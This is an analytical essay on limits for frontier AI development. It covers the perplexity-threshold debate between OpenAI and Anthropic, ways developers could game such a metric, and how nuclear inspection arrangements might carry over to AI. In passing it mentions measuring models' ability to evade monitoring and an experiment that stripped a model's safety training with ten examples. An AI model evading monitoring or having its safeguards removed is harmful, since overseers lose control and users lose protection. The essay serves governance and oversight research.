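OpenAI and Anthropic have recently argued about what a limit on AI should measure. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers promise not to pass common limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he also wanted companies to agree on tests and check one another's safety claims. His main yardstick was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts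 text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 50 per cent has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it 25 per cent has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Developers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the loss.

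OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, and it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.05 below the newest model's figure would have lasted more than two years at the earlier rate, but would last about four months at the later one.

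On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safeguards improved. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

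Perplexity has advantages for an inspector because it is a single number that he could measure inside protected hardware without seeing the weights. But OpenAI had measured it on its own code, which the company would not want to give to competitors. Scores would be comparable only if every company used the same text, and Pachocki acknowledged that comparing companies would be difficult.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. One is that perplexity measures a model only after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and so misses reinforcement learning, the next stage, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site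 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

Kaplan's next point is that a developer could make the score look worse while giving up almost nothing. Under a limit, a company wants a bad score, the reverse of the usual incentive on a test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one piece of text in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of one in 500 million. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms, this alone would raise a loss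 of 0.8 to about 0.99, the level of GPT-3.5, although the model might be nearly as useful as before.

An inspector would notice a missing letter, but a company could choose a subtler handicap, for example by leaving out one kind of text and teaching it later. To rule that out, the inspector would have to examine the training data and code. If a measure is easy to game, he therefore still needs access to the secrets it seemed to let him avoid.

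Perplexity can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. For example, suppose two models each have to choose between two answers. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent, so it is always correct, and its average loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer 99 per cent in nine cases out of ten and 1 per cent in the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, but its average loss is only 0.47, so its perplexity is lower.

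The last drawback Kaplan lists is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest in how any limit works, but anyone can check the argument about GPT-4.5 and o3 if the companies publish their figures. Larsen and colleagues, who belong to neither company, concluded that a limit on perplexity would be good but that other ways of slowing development would be better.

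Kaplan wants to keep perplexity as a measure and also track three other things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Inspectors could measure the first two by testing the finished model in protected hardware. To measure the third, they would have to learn how a company's researchers work, which experiments they run and how much faster they get results with AI, all of which a competitor would very much like to know.

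## Which parts of the nuclear arrangement could an AI agreement copy?

An AI agreement could copy most of the nuclear rules on access, including fixed measuring points, sensitive documents that stay on site and the right to turn down individual inspectors. Nuclear accounting would work for chips but not for models, because someone can copy a model without anything going missing from the inventory. The political bargain would be the hardest part to repeat. In 1967 the countries most worried about their secrets had no nuclear weapons, and the superpowers drafted inspection duties that did not apply to themselves. In AI the United States and China have the most secrets to protect, and an agreement would have to start with them.

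Officials, executives and researchers have debated an "IAEA for AI" since 2023. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argued in 2024 that the agency's verification methods could serve as a model. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think that outsiders could verify and audit limits on AI development. Critics usually reject the comparison on general grounds, such as the difference between the technologies. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined whether 24 of the IAEA's tools had counterparts in AI. She found that a database of public information, such as company announcements, patents and shipping records, was among the easiest to copy because it needs no developer's consent and exposes no secrets. A compulsory list of the hardware in each data centre, modelled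 on the list of nuclear material that each plant sends to the IAEA, would be much harder to copy. Developers could submit it in confidence, but no organisation has the power to demand it.

### Counting chips and watching models

Inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel assemblies, and chips may be easier to trace than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps of the AI supply chain are each carried out by only one to three companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends checking computing power, because even developers struggle to verify the internal properties of their own models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial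 Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and track chips to enforce the limits.

Chips do go missing, however. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. If each ran at 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they would reach 10²⁵ operations, a commonly proposed ceiling, in about three weeks.

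AI inspectors would need to account for the hours chips were used, as well as list the chips. A late stocktaking can reveal a loss of plutonium because the material is still missing months later. Hours of chip use missing from the accounts leave nothing to measure later except what power meters and network devices recorded at the time, so AI inspectors could not make up for a missed period by checking more carefully afterwards.

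The IAEA can also keep the same goal of detecting the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, because physics determines how much a bomb needs. AI has no such constant. Al Ramiah's group wants experts to lower the cap on training as methods improve. Belfield describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that would rise over time, so that the rules cover only a few of the largest models. A rising threshold spares smaller companies, but it would exempt increasingly capable models as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. Belfield assumed that the best models would keep needing far more computing, and wrote that his proposals would be much less attractive otherwise. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations weakens that assumption,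 at least for models on sale.

Accounting does not work for the models themselves. If somebody copies the weights, the developer still has the original, and every total in the books is still correct. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. No inspector could recover all the copies.

The Karlsruhe scientists' idea of watching the doors would work better. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so a device on the data centre's outgoing cables could detect or slow a transfer, and guards could search for portable drives. But the parties would argue about how much surveillance was enough, as Avenhaus warned about large nuclear plants.

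An agreement could still fix the places that inspectors see, such as the chip halls, the power supply, the outgoing cables and a trusted computer for repeating parts of a training run. The developer could keep its research offices closed, much as the plan for the Karlsruhe plant kept inspectors away from the chemical separation process. But the list would go out of date. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997. Euratom and the IAEA took almost six years after signing to settle the last important facility attachments, enough time for AI to change about three to twelve times on that estimate. A technical committee would need the power to change the measuring points without a new treaty.

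### Who could play Euratom's part?

Euratom could do most of the inspecting because it was independent of any single government, its members watched one another, and it could punish companies.

The EU's AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, comes closest to this. But few of the relevant data centres are in the EU. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. All other countries, including those in the EU, share the remaining tenth or so.

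An American inspectorate would cover far more. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive for a body funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. Companies might trust it with their secrets, but Beijing would see Americans checking American companies with those companies' money. The West German government argued in the 1970s that a purely national inspectorate, such as Japan's, was less credible than Euratom and would need more IAEA inspections. By the same reasoning, an American or Chinese inspectorate would need substantial international inspection on top of its own.

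Belfield wants to build an International AI Agency out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. Countries would regulate their own developers, and the agency would monitor the national systems and eventually try out inspections of data centres. He takes the IAEA as his model, but this division of labour is closer to the 1973 agreement. The network includes the United States, Britain, Japan, several other US partners and the EU's AI Office, but not China. In 1967 the Soviet Union refused to let a group of NATO members inspect one another, and China would have much the same reason to reject this network.

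Rivals have more often inspected each other directly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties between two parties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties among many countries used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. For a treaty with many members, they recommend a new international organisation rather than the IAEA. But if the United States and China first made a bilateral agreement, they would probably inspect each other, judging by past treaties.

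Such inspections need not expose much. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because the inspectors did their checking at the gate, neither side had to trust the other's inspectorate or show it how to make a missile. The AI counterpart would be a team that guards the outgoing cables and counts chips as they arrive and leave.

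Inspectors who had to test models would meet more resistance. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Washington would have to exempt foreign inspectors from such orders. According to Chhabra's (2025) testimony to a US Senate committee, Anthropic itself also refuses access to firms anywhere that are majority-owned from countries such as China.

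If the United States and China did rely on national inspectorates, an international team could check the inspectors' work with the sampling method of the 1973 agreement. Suppose national inspectors recompute 100 stretches of a training run. The international team could pick 22 of these at random and watch the same trusted computer repeat them, so the developer would not have to send its weights to a second place. The team would also need to make sure that the original 100 were chosen at random. But at the most sensitive plants, the IAEA's limited inspections soon grew until they nearly matched Euratom's, and both governments would probably demand inspections on that scale from the start.

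### Caps on inspection and the right to refuse

The 1971 limits on inspection days let companies plan for visits and stopped inspectors from using them to harass a plant. An AI agreement could set similar limits, but they would protect developers less because instruments would do much of the checking continuously. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They propose remote monitoring as the main method for AI, with visits when the instruments show something unusual.

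Developers might therefore want a limit on how much data leaves the site. If an inspection could release at most one megabyte, removing a two-terabyte model would take two million inspections. The limit would protect the weights but not the training methods, because a description of a new method might fit on a page. The two sides would also have to agree on what the released data could contain.

A known limit on the number of checks also helps a developer that wants to cheat. Twenty-two random checks would probably expose a developer that had falsified a tenth of its training records, but would have only a 20 per cent chance of doing so if one record in a hundred were false. A developer that knew inspectors could make no more than 22 checks would falsify only a small share of its records.

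Copying the square-root formula for plutonium plants would make this worse. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Under a square-root rule, the permitted inspection time would have grown only a hundredfold, so each day of inspection would have covered a hundred times as much computing. An AI agreement could instead set the chance of detection and calculate the number of checks from it. Häfele's group had wanted a numerical standard like this for nuclear plants.

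The right to refuse individual inspectors would be easy to copy. If China rejected Americans and the United States rejected Chinese inspectors, the agency would need experts from other countries, and AI companies would compete for them. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, by the estimate of Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They worry that an inspectorate could not keep its staff. Low pay would also threaten secrecy. West German politicians feared inspectors in 1967 partly because they might go back to industry, and AI inspectors would have a much stronger reason to do so, since they could multiply their salaries by joining a competitor of a company they had inspected. Euratom's rules on classified information would be a better model than the IAEA's, because they bind officials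 after they leave and oblige member states to prosecute leaks.

The model agreement let a state freely refuse an inspector, but not an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they say the nuclear system does, or as a violation in itself.

Iran's case shows both the need for such a rule and its weakness. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, dates Iran's retreat from the Additional Protocol to 2021. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants soon afterwards. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) recounts that Iran then accused the agency's head of partiality. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors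 out of the bombed plants, and that the agency could not verify how much uranium the plants held. A country hiding a weapons programme would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared their reports would help its enemies choose targets.

Brundage (2025) notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, even though they agreed on most of the facts. Inspectors can count centrifuges much more easily than they can establish intentions. Brundage adds that an agency cannot decide by itself what to do about a country that breaks the rules. Andersson Sundén's group wants unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, because governments have rarely demanded inspections of a country with a powerful protector. In AI, the suspected country might itself be a great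 power with a veto in the UN Security Council.

### What the leaders would have to open

NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a "golden rule" of arms control, under which a treaty's rights and duties must apply equally to all its members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty broke this rule. The American and British offers to open their civil nuclear plants to inspection partly made up for this, and West Germany treated them as essential to its consent.

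Countries with little advanced AI to inspect are now asking the countries that lead in AI to accept inspection. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body to verify compliance. Germany, Canada and the Netherlands signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

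The signatories have much less to bargain with than West Germany had. The superpowers needed Bonn's signature because they wanted to limit what West Germany could build. A promise by Norway not to train giant models would not persuade Washington to admit inspectors. Belfield suggests allowing only countries with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. That could influence importers, but hardly the United States, whose companies design many of these chips. Washington would also be reluctant to sell them to China in return for inspections. Chhabra called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

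The United States and China could offer each other equal access. Each would then have a reason to keep the rules moderate, since its own companies would be subject to them. Foster used this argument to reassure the West German ambassador in 1967. Equal access might also lead both sides to accept rules too weak to catch anyone. Brundage warns that an agreement might cover only the most extreme risks because the parties could agree on nothing else.

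A national security exemption could exclude most of what an AI agreement would otherwise cover. President Johnson excluded activities of "direct national security significance" from his offer, which still left hundreds of power stations and fuel plants open to inspection. Civil and military AI are harder to separate because the same chips and models can serve both. CFR notes June 2026 reports that Anthropic had sent engineers to work with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. If such work exempted a model or a data centre, inspectors might see very little of the most advanced AI.

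For talks among the leaders in AI, the centrifuge project of 1980–83 is a better precedent than Johnson's offer. Countries with similar secrets, including the nuclear-armed United States, agreed on visits that all of them would accept. But the six governments were allies, and they still needed more than two years.

Companies could accept outside inspection before governments do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give an outside evaluation team desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), the team could publish its key findings without Anthropic's editing, including what access it had been unable to get. Elon Musk and Sam Altman expressed support within hours. Like the offers of 1967, the promise is voluntary, and the company can choose whom to invite.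 But the right to publish refusals of access would be a useful rule for an international agreement. It resembles the IAEA director general's duty to tell the Board when a state has restricted access because of unusual circumstances.

### Holding back ratification

Either the United States or China could copy West Germany's tactic of signing first and ratifying only when it was satisfied with the inspection terms. No agreement on advanced AI would achieve much without both of them, so each would have great bargaining power. But both could use the tactic at once, each waiting for the other to give way.

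Delay would also do more harm than it did in the 1970s. West Germany took five and a half years to ratify, and Euratom inspected its civil plants throughout. AI developers face no international inspection, and their models would keep improving during the talks.

A clause of the model agreement let inspectors go beyond a plant's strategic points until the state and the IAEA had settled the arrangements for that plant. An AI agreement could likewise give inspectors wider access to data centres until the parties agreed on the measuring points, which would discourage delay after ratification.

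The US and China could prepare the technical work before agreeing a treaty, through the AI dialogue announced in September (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which would go well beyond what the governments have announced. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

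### The protocol that failed

Governments have also tried to write inspection rules for the drug and biotechnology industries, and failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but sets up no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain facilities, allow visits to them, and accept investigations of suspected violations. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text of more than 200 pages. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it even with changes, and the talks collapsed.

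*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasons in full, including the risk to trade secrets. Mahley argued that a plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, that its equipment layout reveals why it is efficient, and that inspectors might infer such things despite every precaution. A company that used the protections heavily might also look as if it had something to hide.

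But Mahley gave more weight to the claim that inspections would not work. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and they changed often. Better protection for trade secrets would not have answered this objection. He also wanted to protect secret American research on defence against biological weapons, and he objected to other countries' demands to end export controls.

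Industry still had some influence on the outcome. The American drug makers' association accepted yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but opposed routine visits and insisted on managed access. A badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had made companies wary. The protections they won weakened the draft, which made it easier for officials to argue that the draft was not worth the risk. The Defense Department and the CIA also had secrets to guard, so trade secrets probably contributed to the rejection without being enough to cause it.

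Supporters of the protocol thought that even limited visits would deter cheating. The Arms Control Association cited Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who argued that a government would want to hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant. If it had to declare the plant and might receive inspectors there, it would have to build a secret one, which would be more likely to be discovered. Mahley did not really answer this argument in his statement, because a visit can deter cheating without finding anything.

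AI developers could help design inspections before the rules are settled. In the nuclear case, the Karlsruhe company Alkem worked on the inspection method in the 1960s, before the IAEA settled its rules. CSIS, a Washington think tank, credits the American chemical industry with helping to design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Drug makers made the mistake of waiting, and industry experts drew up a similar plan for biology, under CSIS's auspices, only after the protocol on biological weapons had failed.

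Mahley said inspections worked for chemical weapons because a limited number of recognisable plants make the main ingredients, whereas almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. Training the largest AI models resembles the chemical case, since it takes thousands of chips in a few big data centres. Adapting a published model resembles the biological case. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. An inspectorate could hope to visit every data centre capable of a very large training run, but it could not list every computer on which someone might adapt a published model.
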